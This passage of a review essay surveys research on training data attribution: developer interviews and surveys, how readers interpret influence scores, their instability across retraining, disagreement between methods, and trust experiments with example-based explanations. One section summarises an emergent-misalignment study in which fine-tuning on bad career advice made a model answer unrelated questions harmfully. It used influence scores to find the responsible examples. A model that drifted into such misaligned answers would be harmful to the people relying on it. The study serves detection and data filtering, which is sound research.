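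### How many examples, and for what benefit?

The survey's firmest result is that participants preferred ten examples to one. Most chose ten, the maximum on offer, so it is unclear whether they would have preferred 12 or 200. Participants said that a group of examples gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their hypothesis about its cause. They also wanted the group to be varied but small enough to manage, so the ideal number is probably not very large for someone who reads every example.

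The tool may also have encouraged people to choose large groups. It displayed the simulated effect of changing all the selected examples, and some participants tried every option and submitted the one with the largest improvement. Changing ten influential examples usually does more than changing one, so these participants may have chosen the biggest repair rather than the display that best explained the error, which was what the researchers were asking about. Some participants, however, worried that changing a large group would alter the model's behaviour elsewhere, which may have steered them towards smaller groups. The survey supports group attribution in general, but it did not compare methods for choosing the group.

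The relabelling option could replace a correct label with a wrong one, because if the model had already classified a training photograph correctly, the tool changed the label to the second most likely species. A developer who chose this option to fix mistakes in the data might therefore see photographs with nothing wrong with them. Relabelling was the least popular action overall, but we can't tell from the survey whether respondents disliked the idea or this version of it.

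The researchers also did not measure whether the preferred settings helped. Participants wrote down why they thought the model had made the error and how they would fix it, and the researchers sorted these answers into themes without scoring them as right or wrong. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, the 2026 experiments on fine-tuning language models, gives a reason to doubt that popular actions are effective. The paper used influence functions on four open models, with roughly one to seven billion parameters, to find the training examples that most affected whether a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. The experiments then changed 2.5% of the training data. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the behaviour consistently, and by more than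 rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

Rewriting a response is most like relabelling a photograph, which accounted for only 23% of the choices in the survey. The comparison is loose, because the rewritten responses taught the desired behaviour directly, while correcting a bird label only fixes an error. Still, it shows that developers' preferences among actions could be a poor guide to what a tool should recommend.

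The choice of participants also limits both stages. The researchers recruited through their own contacts for both the interviews and the survey. For the survey, they asked their contacts to pass on the link, advertised on X and LinkedIn, and paid each participant €25. People who answer such an advertisement may be more interested in explanations than most developers. Of the 31 participants, 14 worked in academia, and most had between one and five years of experience with machine learning. Several commented that the interface was unfamiliar, so the choices reflect first impressions of a tool that people would normally learn over weeks.

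The change from interviews to a survey probably narrowed the answers too. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025) compared ways of asking people what they need explained. Surveys produced fewer distinct needs per person than interviews that introduced a list of categories only at a late stage, which produced the most, almost 15. In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, the fixed settings didn't let participants ask for an explanation of several errors at once. Participants still raised this in their comments, reasoning that one misidentified tern is unlikely to be the only one.

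### Developers or end-users?

Nguyen and colleagues drew different conclusions from the same interviews. In 2023 they urged researchers to study how TDA could help people work with a model, and reported that the end-users had responded well to the idea. In 2024 they concluded that TDA is better suited to model development than to people who use finished systems, and they surveyed only developers. One abstract of the 2024 paper gives the number of interviews as six, which is the number of developers interviewed, but the full text gives it as ten.

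The papers differ partly because they emphasise different answers. The two human-resources workers did not know what data their chatbots had learned from and, according to the 2024 paper, thought it mattered little to their work because they could not change it. Yet when the interviewers described TDA, both could name training examples they would like to see. The 2023 paper gives more weight to these ideas than the 2024 paper, which emphasises the workers' indifference to training data.

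If an explanation has to lead to a change in the data, developers are a better audience than end-users, who cannot make that change. Developers also already look at the data when something goes wrong. Later work often assumes that its readers are developers too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, presents TDA as a way to filter out harmful examples before training the next generation of models. Matlin and colleagues write for developers who choose a language model's initial training data.

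There is also a good case for designing attributions for end-users. Their main problem was deciding when to trust an output, and a better data-cleaning tool doesn't help them make that decision. The doctor objected to long exchanges with the system but still wanted to see similar cases, so users' lack of time may call for quick explanations rather than none. The 2024 survey included no end-users, so it is not evidence against designing for them.

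The narrower focus is therefore reasonable for influence scores, which answer a question that developers have and the four end-users mostly did not. It doesn't suit example-based explanations in general, because the doctor asked for similar cases. The interviews covered only one doctor and three chatbot users, too few to rule out an interest in influence among other end-users. For instance, a loan applicant who wants to contest a rejection might want to know whether a faulty record caused it.

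Neither stage included anyone who checks models from outside or supplies data to them, though other researchers design methods for these groups. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* distinguishes developers from "external attributors", such as data providers who want to know how much their contribution was worth. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier describe an auditor who needs to find the document that best supports a chatbot's answer. They built a test for this from 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, so they would know which article each answer should lead to. In the terms used here, their auditor wants a corroborative source. We don't know whether working auditors would ask for the same thing, but a few interviews could begin to answer that.

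### Developers since 2024

Practitioners' need for tools that work out of the box has become easier to meet. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software library that can handle very large language models, and notes that applying TDA at that scale otherwise takes a lot of engineering. *Traceprop* (2026) describes a way to record the necessary gradients while the model trains, which avoids one or two further passes through the data. For a model with a billion parameters, its overhead is a quarter of that of the best existing tool.

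Companies have also begun to sell TDA. Seekr's documentation page *training data attribution* describes a feature that traces a fine-tuned model's response to question-and-answer pairs in its training data and marks each pair's influence as high, medium or low. These labels are about as simple as an attribution can be and would suit the survey participants who found the loss unintuitive, but they omit distinctions that others wanted, such as whether removing or correcting a pair would help. Such products make TDA more accessible to developers, but that is not evidence that it helps them debug better.

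Studies from 2025 and 2026 that observe developers using a TDA tool are hard to find. The nearest test other debugging aids, and some are very small. *HiBug2* (2025) presents a tool that groups a classifier's errors by the visual features the images share, much as some survey participants had wanted. Four practitioners compared it with an earlier version, and all preferred it on every criterion. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) tested, in six debugging sessions with computer science students, whether people could mark the concepts, or human-recognisable features, that an image classifier should not rely on. The students judged what the model had learned but did not look for the training examples responsible.

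*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026), a larger study, comes closer to measuring the benefit of an explanation. In it, 21 people with experience of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, chose repairs for four real faults. They saw an automatic diagnosis for two of the faults and only the usual evidence, such as logs and model outputs, for the other two. The researchers knew the correct repair for each fault, so they could score people's decisions as well as ask for their opinions. Nguyen and colleagues could not score decisions in their survey because they had picked naturally occurring errors with no single known cause.

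AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and engineers increasingly direct and review that work. The telecommunications and health-care developers of 2023 worked in different settings, and their successors may not work this way. Still, some of the needs they reported depend on whether a person or an agent does the debugging. An agent can install and run a software library, so ease of use matters less than it did. It can also read thousands of training examples, which removes the main reason to stop at ten.

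Other needs should last longer. Faulty data will still cause faulty models, and someone will still have to know the subject well enough to tell, for example, a tern from a gull. People who debug with an AI assistant also still have to recognise faults in the data. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) studied novices who used ChatGPT to debug machine-learning code with three planted problems. One was a class with too few examples, and another was a training set that differed from the test set because nobody had shuffled the data before splitting it. A ranking of influential examples might give a clue to either problem but would not identify it directly.

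An engineer who reviews an agent's work is also more like an end-user. She might have to decide quickly whether to accept a report that the classifier mistakes terns for gulls because most of its training photographs of beaches show gulls, with a few of those photographs attached. She needs a reason to trust the agent's interpretation as well as the attribution scores behind it. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that an example can score highly because of another feature that occurs alongside the one of interest. The beach photographs might also share a camera or a time of day, for example.

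A claim about the data may be more useful to such a reviewer than a ranking, because she can test it. Matlin and colleagues argue for this in the training of language models, since a ranking of documents applies only to the training run that produced it, while a property of the data can be checked on new datasets. They suggest running a small trial before a large run and measuring the model's other abilities in case the change harms them. The survey participants also worried about side effects. The engineer could ask the agent to add photographs of terns on sand, retrain the classifier several times, and check both its errors on terns and its accuracy on every other bird.

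## What does an influential example tell its reader?

A developer who sees a training photograph of a gull on sand beside her misclassified tern still has to decide what to conclude from it. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that people can read the same influential example either as a related case to compare with the one in front of them (a "bifactual" reading) or as a cause without which the model would have behaved differently (a "counterfactual" reading).

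### Two readings of a tiger

Their illustration is a classifier that decides whether the animal in a photograph is a carnivore. It correctly labels a cat a carnivore, and an influence method returns a training photograph of a tiger. On the counterfactual reading, the tiger helped the model recognise the cat, so the reader looks for something they share, such as membership of the cat family or striped fur. Then the classifier wrongly labels a lion a non-carnivore, and the method returns the same tiger. The reader may now take the tiger as a related case and ask why the model got it right and the lion wrong. Stripes could again seem to explain the result, this time because the lion has none.

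An influence score supports only the counterfactual reading, because it does not measure resemblance. Someone who takes the tiger as a related case may feel reassured that the model has seen animals like her cat, but the score is not evidence of that. Researchers have also treated influence as a form of similarity, in an experiment with people on predicting water pipe failures.

An influence score predicts how much the loss would change without a training example, and the change is usually too small to alter the label. A reader who thinks the model would have given a different answer without that one example will normally be wrong, even if the ranking is perfect. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured the change for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, they removed the training image with the highest influence score and retrained. The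 loss on the test image rose by 0.0106 on average, which would take the probability of the right label from 90% to about 89%.

The reader may also get the direction of the influence wrong. If the model learned from the tiger to recognise carnivores, the tiger made it more likely to label the lion a carnivore, and without the tiger the model would have been more confident in its mistake. If the model instead learned to look for stripes, the tiger may have contributed to the error. To tell these cases apart, the reader needs to know the sign of the score and which label the loss refers to.

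According to Jacovi and colleagues, the ambiguity arises because the explanation leaves out how the model represents the relationship between the two images, so readers guess. Someone who guesses that the classifier relies on stripes should expect it to call a zebra a carnivore, and if it doesn't, she has to revise her guess. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the reader's idea of the model passes such tests, and they recommend tools that let her try more cases. Their analysis draws on psychological research into how people explain behaviour. They did not show influential examples to anyone, so we don't know how common each reading is.

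### The same outliers in many lists

The same influential photographs may appear for many different outputs, even though a row of five looks like an explanation of one in particular. Barshan and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled these 50,000 places, so each appeared about ten times on average. The model also fitted these images poorly, giving their labels an average probability of only about 51%.

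A badly fitted example can rank as the most influential for unrelated test cases because its gradient is large. In a toy model with two parameters, where the Hessian makes no difference, an outlier has the gradient (6, 8) and two ordinary training examples have the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 3). For a test case with the gradient (1, 0), the outlier's influence is 6 and the highest influence of an ordinary example is 3. For a test case with the gradient (0, 1), these values are 8 and 3. The outlier ranks first for both test cases, although their gradients are orthogonal.

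Barshan and colleagues' remedy is to divide each influence score by how far the example moves the model's parameters overall:

$$\text{relative influence of } z \;=\; \frac{\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)}{\lVert H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)\rVert}$$

In the toy model, the outlier's gradient has length 10, so its scores fall to 0.6 and 0.8. The ordinary examples have gradients of length 3 and now score 1 on the test cases they match, so they rank first. On CIFAR10, this change raised the number of different images in the lists from 4,869 to about 26,400.

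One model, trained to identify the language of a surname, correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. To explain this prediction, ordinary influence scores picked six Russian surnames from the training data, including Tokovoi and Bakai, that the model misclassified as Japanese. Relative influence picked Russian surnames ending in "kov", such as Gasyukov and Tsayukov.

Barshan and colleagues consider the second list more intuitive and worry that the first would undermine trust. They suggest a large user study but did not run one. More trust may not be a good thing here, since the classifier was right on only 71% of test names. The first list, of misclassified names, at least shows that the classifier is weak on Russian surnames, and readers can't see this from the second list. Barshan and colleagues accept that a data scientist with faulty data may want to see both.

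Dividing the score also changes what it means. The example with the highest relative influence has the most effect on the output for a given amount of change to the model, but it may not be the example whose removal would affect the output most. In the experiment with handwritten digits, removing the top example by relative influence raised the test loss almost as much as removing the top example by ordinary influence (0.0084 compared with 0.0106), and disturbed the losses on the training set only about a tenth as much.

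### Scores that change from one training run to the next

An influence score comes from one trained model, but the same data can produce many different models because training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) tests how much of the leave-one-out effect remains despite this randomness.

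Suppose a developer removes one photograph, retrains five times from different starting points, and finds that the loss on the tern changes by +0.15, −0.20, +0.05, +0.25 and −0.10. The average change is +0.03, but individual results typically differ from it by about 0.18. If she had retrained only once, she might have concluded that the photograph was helpful, harmful or almost irrelevant.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits and on 500 photographs from CIFAR10. They trained with and without each training example, from ten random starting points, and kept five late versions of the model from each run. They then tested whether each training example's average effect on each test image differed from zero. The p-value is the probability of seeing an average at least that far from zero if the example had no effect, and researchers usually want it below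 0.05. The average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs.

Starting points mattered more than the order of the data. When the starting point was fixed and only the order varied, the average p-value fell to 0.025 for the digits but was still 0.49 for the photographs. The p-values were higher for larger models. A vision transformer, a bigger and more modern type of network, averaged 0.79 on the digits even with a fixed starting point.

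Some pairs of training and test images had a stable relationship in most of the experiments, but such pairs were rare. Nguyen, Seo and Oh recommend trusting attributions only for these pairs. Finding them takes repeated retraining, which influence functions are meant to avoid. A reader cannot tell from one ranked list which entries are stable. Even a score that barely changes between runs doesn't guarantee a stable effect, because one of the methods they tested gave very stable scores for the digits even though the true effects were not stable.

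None of the methods' average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effect. Influence functions instead tracked the effect of training the finished model for one more step on the example. This helps explain why Koh and Liang found a much closer match in 2017, because they compared their estimates with the results of training the existing model further rather than starting again. An influence score may therefore describe reasonably well how a small update on an example would change the current model, yet still be a poor guide to how the model would have turned out without that example.

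These datasets were tiny so that the researchers could check every pair. In larger datasets, each example matters less, so its effect may be even harder to separate from chance. Removing a group of examples usually has a larger effect, which is another reason to use groups, as developers preferred in the 2024 survey.

### Methods that disagree

The choice of method also affects the list. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to eight billion parameters, fine-tuned for five tasks. They sorted the methods into four families. One uses gradients, as influence functions do. The other three compare texts by the model's internal activity, by the numbers a separate program uses to represent each text's meaning (an embedding), or by the words they share.

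Rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with rankings from embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth also took pairs of training documents and tried to predict from one method's scores which document another method would rank higher, a test where guessing would succeed half the time. Accuracy was reliably above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when a word-overlap method was paired with an embedding method.

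They then read the documents that four of the methods rated most similar, in 60 comparisons. Word overlap often matched documents because they contained the same stock instructions. Methods based on gradients, internal activity and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the date when the model's knowledge ends. These two kinds of document have no topic in common, but in both the model does something other than simply carry out the task. A person who expected a shared topic would probably dismiss the match as an error.

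The methods measure different things, so disagreement between them doesn't show that any of them is wrong. But a reader who sees one list of influential examples may think it is the only one possible. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose a method because it supports the claim they want to make about the data. In a dispute over which works shaped an output, for example, a company and a novelist could each present a list that favours their side.

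### What influential examples contain

Two experiments from late 2026 tested whether influential examples have the properties a reader would expect. Both used language models and checked their rankings or data by retraining, rather than only inspecting a few lists by eye.

The November experiment is the retraining study by Sindlinger and colleagues described earlier, which covered four grammatical constructions as well as facts. With the best of three influence methods, 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the right construction for test sentences such as "There are few cars". The share was 51% for questions such as "Which girls ran?" and for words such as "anymore", which usually need a negation, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself".

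Those figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced a correct sentence than an almost identical wrong one, such as "The boy hurt herself". Someone investigating a real output rarely has such a pair. Using only the correct sentence worked about as well for two of the constructions but was not enough for reflexives or words like "anymore".

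Most of the sentences without the target construction were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "his" and "himself" go with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a parallel study of 15 grammatical patterns, in which removing influential sentences of this indirect kind reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. So a list with no reflexives does not necessarily mean that the method has failed.

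When a model trained on Wikipedia had learned a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, the most influential sentences usually lacked one or both of the names a reader would expect. Across the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact tested, 19% mentioned both names and 66% mentioned only one. Others contained a phrase such as "capital of" but neither name. About a fifth of all the sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers put down to an adjustment in their scores that favours short texts.

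A mention of Paris alone may have helped, since a model can learn to favour a common answer without learning the fact. Its apparent influence may also be an error of the method, and the experiment cannot fully separate these explanations. The models were small, with a design from 2019, and the researchers trained each only once. Even so, the results fit the earlier distinction between contributive and corroborative sources, because many of the influential sentences did not support the fact.

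The other experiment, from September 2026, was on emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a language model on bad advice in one field makes it give harmful answers in others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A second language model judged about 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions to be misaligned.

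Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Each result was averaged over 12 training runs, so the scores reflected a real difference between examples that all look like bad advice.

To find out how the most influential examples differed from the rest, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. The most influential examples were more likely to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but the correlations were moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings also changed the model's behaviour less than choosing it by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation of why these examples matter.

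Someone who reads the ten most influential examples would probably notice the overconfidence and conclude that it caused the misalignment. She would be partly right, but removing every overconfident example should improve the model less than removing the influential ones. Her theory might also not hold for the next model. Influence scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs of the same model, but for career and educational advice the correlations between different models were sometimes negative.

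The runs agree much more than the results of Nguyen, Seo and Oh would suggest. One likely reason is that Paulo and colleagues explained a general tendency, measured over 440 answers, instead of the output for a single test case. They also compared estimated scores with each other rather than the true effects of removing single examples, and the estimates could agree even if they shared an error.

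### Choosing a few examples to show

The measure that Schoenegger and Roth proposed in January 2026, mentioned earlier, scores the choice of which few examples to display. Let *g* be the gradient for the output to be explained, and let *g₁* to *g_k* be the gradients of the *k* chosen examples. The selection relevance score is

$$\xi \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g\rVert^{2}}{\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g-\sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i\,g_i\big\rVert^{2}}, \qquad t_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i = 1$$

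where E is an average over outputs. The weights *t* mix the chosen gradients into an approximation of *g*, and a smaller error gives a higher score. Schoenegger and Roth report it in decibels, 10 log₁₀ ξ. At 0 decibels the mix does no better than a list of zeros.

Suppose a model has two parameters and its output's gradient is (3, 4), which has a squared length of 25. Two ordinary training examples have the gradients (4, 2) and (2, 4). When these are weighted by ¼ and ¾, their sum is (2.5, 3.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5. The score is 25 ÷ 0.5 = 50, or about 17 decibels.

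Two outliers have the gradients (27, 0) and (0, 27). If the Hessian makes no difference, their influence scores are 81 and 108, compared with 20 and 22 for the ordinary examples, so a tool that shows the two highest-scoring examples would show the outliers. The best mix of the outliers is (13, 14), with a squared error of 200, which gives a score of 25 ÷ 200 = 0.125, or about −9 decibels.

Schoenegger and Roth applied the score to three language models with up to about one billion parameters. For each of 1,000 test cases, they chose ten examples from 86,600 candidates:

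| How the ten examples were chosen | Score in decibels |
|---|---|
| Largest influence scores, two methods | −22.9 and −22.3 |
| At random | −2.6 |
| Smallest influence scores | −0.1 |
| Greatest word overlap with the test case | +22.2 |
| Word overlap, adjusted to cover more varied examples | +30.0 |

The most influential examples did far worse than random ones. Choosing the most helpful or the most harmful gave almost the same result. Schoenegger and Roth also tried a strategy that trades some influence for variety, so that the chosen examples represent more of the top 100. This improved selections based on influence by a few decibels, but they were still well below random.

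The score also penalises size, which makes these results harder to interpret. In the toy case, the outliers' mix of (13, 14) points in almost the same direction as (3, 4). It scores badly because it is nearly four times as long, and weights that add up to one cannot shrink it. The least influential examples come close to 0 decibels, the score for an explanation with no content. They beat random choice mainly by avoiding large errors, which doesn't make them good explanations. When Schoenegger and Roth dropped the rule about the weights, the order of the strategies did not change substantially, but those experiments were preliminary.

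They also checked whether a high score predicts what happens when a model takes one training step on the chosen examples. Among selections above 0 decibels, higher scores went with larger increases in the probability of the original output (correlation 0.58). This correlation seems to come from the selections based on word overlap. For those based on influence, it was negative in all three models.

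The score is therefore better evidence that the top-ranked examples are a poor summary than evidence of what to show instead. Schoenegger and Roth did not test readers, and they say a high score does not establish that an explanation is faithful to the model. For instance, selections based on word overlap score well, but word overlap does not measure influence.

### Attributing a trait instead of an output

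Influence functions explain the probability of all the words in an answer together, including many that its reader does not care about. For example, a chatbot's violent advice might also mention identity checks and freedom of speech. Kowal and colleagues proposed Concept Influence in February 2026 to attribute a named trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy, to training examples instead.

The method starts with a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers associate with the trait. Let *a(x)* be the list of numbers that one layer of the model produces for a text *x*, and let *v* be the direction. The strength of the trait is then *v · a(x)*. For example, if *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and the layer produces (5, 10), the strength is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Concept Influence puts the gradient of this strength where the influence formula has the gradient of the test loss:

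$$\text{influence of } z \text{ on trait } v \;=\; \nabla\big(v\cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

As in the usual formula, the sign depends on whether the researcher describes adding or removing the example.

Kowal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model they fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When asked how to get revenge, the model recommended a black-market weapon. They grouped the training examples using a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into recognisable features with short labels. The top groups under ordinary influence functions had labels such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while those under Concept Influence included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

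The second set looks like a better explanation of violent advice, and it partly answers Jacovi and colleagues' complaint because it names something the model represents. But the developer chose the trait "evil" in advance, so Concept Influence would return the examples most connected with it even if the answer had another cause. The labels for the groups also came from Gemma rather than the Qwen model that gave the advice, so they describe how Gemma represents the training texts.

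Kowal and colleagues present Concept Influence as more explainable, but they support this claim with examples such as the revenge prompt, not with evidence from readers. In the retraining experiments described earlier, which a language model judged, the method generally separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions, which supports using it for filtering. They warn that people who look through a few top examples can miss patterns or see what they expect to see. The same could happen to someone reading group labels.

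A much faster version of Concept Influence skips the gradients and measures only how strongly each training text shows the trait. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. On real conversations between people and an assistant, it gave the best balance of safety and ability, using only 5% of the data. But its scores no longer estimate what adding or removing an example would do, so the examples it finds are better read as related cases than as causes.

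## Do attributions help only when the model is accurate?

Two sources suggest that training examples may help people only when a model is already accurate, which would make TDA least useful where people most need an explanation. In the 2023 interviews, two developers said that a model has to perform well before explanations are useful to them. In a 2019 experiment on water pipes, influential examples raised people's trust in an accurate model but had no clear effect on their trust in a poor one.

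### The developers' remark

Nguyen and colleagues report that the two developers, who worked in telecommunications and health care, both used explanations to present models to their business. The developers' experience was with feature attributions, not training examples.

They also had different reasons for wanting explanations. The health-care developer used explanations to win over customers and convince them to follow the model's suggestions. An explanation of a poor model is unlikely to convince customers, and if it did, they would be worse off because they would follow poor suggestions. The telecommunications developer built models mainly to learn which factors contribute to faults in a product. A model that predicts the faults badly has probably not picked up those factors, so explaining it would reveal little about the product.

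Neither reason applies to debugging, where the developer wants to explain the model's mistakes. The models in the 2024 survey were often wrong, and the developers who took part still had many comments about the errors. The remark is therefore reasonable advice about presenting a model to customers, but it is weak evidence about whether TDA helps with a poor model.

### The water-pipe experiment

*Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the few experiments that showed people training examples chosen by influence functions. The 22 participants, mostly researchers and students, acted as water company managers deciding whether to replace a pipe before it failed. The data were real records of 9,062 pipes from one region of a city, including each pipe's age, diameter, length and number of past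 failures. Zhou and colleagues trained two neural networks on these records, one with 90% accuracy and a smaller one, trained for fewer steps, with 55% accuracy.

In each task, the participant saw a model's prediction that a pipe would fail in the next year, along with the model's accuracy. The participant then saw the ten training pipes with the most influence on the prediction, the ten with the least, both sets, or none, before deciding whether to replace the pipe and rating their trust in the prediction from 1 to 9.

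The training pipes appeared on a chart with one vertical axis for each attribute. Each pipe was a line that crossed each axis at the pipe's value for that attribute. The pipe in question was red, and more influential pipes had thicker lines. A participant could quickly see whether the influential pipes were similar in age and size to the red one, and whether they had failed.

Each of the eight tasks combined one of four displays with one of two levels of accuracy, and everyone did all eight twice, with different pipes each time. Some people give higher ratings than others, so Zhou and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1. For someone whose ratings ranged from 3 to 8, a rating of 6 became 0.6.

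When the model was 90% accurate, trust differed significantly between the four displays (Friedman test, χ² = 21.7, p < 0.001). Participants trusted the prediction more when they saw the ten most influential pipes than when they saw none (p < 0.001) or the ten least influential (p < 0.001). They also trusted it more when they saw both sets than when they saw none (p < 0.004). When the model was 55% accurate, trust did not differ significantly between the displays. Participants trusted the 90% model more than the 55% model with every display.

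Zhou and colleagues conclude that showing influential examples increases trust, but only if the examples are highly influential and the model performs well. A shorter report, *Effects of Influence on User Trust in Predictive Decision Making* (2019), gives the same finding in almost the same words, so it should not count as a replication.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

The published analysis does not show whether seeing the influential pipes helped participants make better decisions. They decided whether to replace each pipe, but the analysis covers only their trust ratings and some bodily signals. A rise in trust could mean that participants had understood something about the model, or only that a chart full of real pipes looked convincing.

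Zhou and colleagues also did not report a test of whether the effect of the examples differed between the two models. Such a test is needed to claim that the examples helped only when the model was accurate. For example, imagined results might show the most influential pipes raising trust by 0.20 at 90% accuracy and by 0.08 at 55%, each with a standard error of 0.06. The first rise would be significant, at 3.3 standard errors above zero, and the second would not, at 1.3. But the difference between them would be 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.085 if the two estimates are independent. That is 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. With 22 people in the study, a modest rise in trust at 55% could have gone unnoticed.

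The statistics for the 90% model also seem to overstate the evidence. For the comparison between the most and least influential pipes, the paper reports a Wilcoxon statistic of 61.5, with p < 0.001. (The paper labels it Z, but a number that large must be a sum of ranks.) With one pair of ratings from each of 22 people, a statistic of 61.5 would give a p-value of about 0.035, which is above the paper's threshold of 0.013. A p-value below 0.001 would require more pairs, so the analysis probably treated each person's two rounds as if they came from different people. Because two ratings by the same person tend to be alike, counting them separately makes the p-value too small.

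The bodily signals add little. Sensors recorded each participant's skin conductance and the blood flow in a finger, both of which change with arousal. Zhou and colleagues list 22 measures taken from these signals and report significant differences between the displays for three, all with the 90% model. In all three cases, the display with both sets of pipes stood out. Showing only the ten most influential pipes also raised trust, but the paper reports no matching change in the signals for that display.

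Even if trust really did rise only for the accurate model, the reason is unclear. A model that is 55% accurate on a yes-or-no decision is not much better than a coin toss, so participants had good reason to ignore whatever came with its predictions. The pipes shown as influential may also have made less sense for the weaker network. Participants would then have been reacting to worse examples as well as to lower accuracy, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

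The paper also confuses influence with similarity, describing the most influential pipes as the most similar to the one in question and the least influential as the least similar. Participants could see on the chart how alike the pipes were, and resemblance may be what reassured them. If so, nearest-neighbour examples, which the experiment did not include, might have raised trust just as much with far less computation. The paper's influence formula also gives signed scores, so the ten lowest-ranked pipes may have had a large effect in the opposite direction instead of a small one.

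### When people see the mistakes themselves

Zhou and colleagues told participants how accurate the model was, but people who use a model for a while also judge its accuracy from the mistakes they see. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, compared the effects of stated and observed accuracy in large randomised experiments that did not show participants training examples. They measured trust by ratings and by how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on what people had observed. A stated accuracy of 90% may therefore have less influence on a manager who has seen several pipes dug up because the model predicted they would fail, only to be found sound.

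In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) varied how often a classifier mislabeled images. The classifier was a neural network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. In one experiment, 165 people judged its output at error rates of 3%, 30% or 60%. In another, with 184 people, the error rates were 4%, 12%, 20% and 28%. Some participants saw training digits that explained each label, and others saw only the label.

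The examples were nearest neighbours, not influential examples. The team found them with a simpler program that looks for past cases resembling a new one, and used the network to decide which image features should count most in the comparison.

Trust fell as errors became more common, and examples did not raise it. Examples and error rate did not interact significantly, either for trust or for how correct people thought the classifier was. So in these experiments, examples did not increase trust even in a classifier that was right 96% or 97% of the time.

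Ford and colleagues say that trust begins to fall at an error rate of about 4%. That was the lowest rate in their second experiment and the next was 12%, so the fall could begin anywhere between the two.

Examples did lead people to judge individual mistakes as more correct. Suppose the network classifies a hastily written 7 as a 1, and the tool shows three training images of a 1 that look much like that 7. The mistake now seems understandable, and in a sense the reader has learned something true about the network, but the digit is still a 7. A developer who sees the label as nearly right may be slower to fix the problem, and an end-user may be more willing to accept the label.

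These results differ from those on water pipes but don't directly contradict them. Almost anyone can read a digit, so participants could check each label without help and the examples had little to add, whereas nobody can tell from a chart whether a pipe will fail next year. People may lean more on examples when they can't judge the output themselves, which is also when they are least able to notice that the examples are misleading.

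Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, later reported three studies with the same kind of examples, the same digits and error rates from 3% to 60%. They too found that examples made errors seem "less incorrect" without improving trust. Two of these studies are probably the 2020 experiments, and the third may be an earlier study, with an error rate of 20%, that the 2020 paper describes. The two publications are best read as one body of evidence, because adding their participants together would probably count some people twice.

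How accurate a model seems also depends on which cases people see. Auditors usually have time to look at only a few cases, so Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2023) studied this effect with 320 people in *Caution to the Exemplars*. They showed participants a model's explanations either for unambiguous cases, where human labellers agreed on the answer, or for ambiguous ones, where they disagreed. They used one image dataset and one tabular dataset.

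In unambiguous cases, people put more trust in explanations that remained plausible. Highly implausible explanations were easier to spot in these cases, which reduced trust. The size and direction of the effect depended on the type of data and the quality of the explanation. In the bird example, training photographs of terns would look clearly wrong next to a sharp picture of a gull, but might seem plausible next to a grey shape in fog.

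Accuracy is hard to study on its own because a good classifier tends to fail on difficult photographs, where its mistakes look forgivable, while a poor one also fails on easy ones. When trust falls with accuracy, people may be reacting to the number of mistakes or to how obvious they are. An auditor who sees only ambiguous cases could also think well of a poor model, because she cannot tell which of its labels are wrong.

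### Why accuracy could matter in a yes-or-no task

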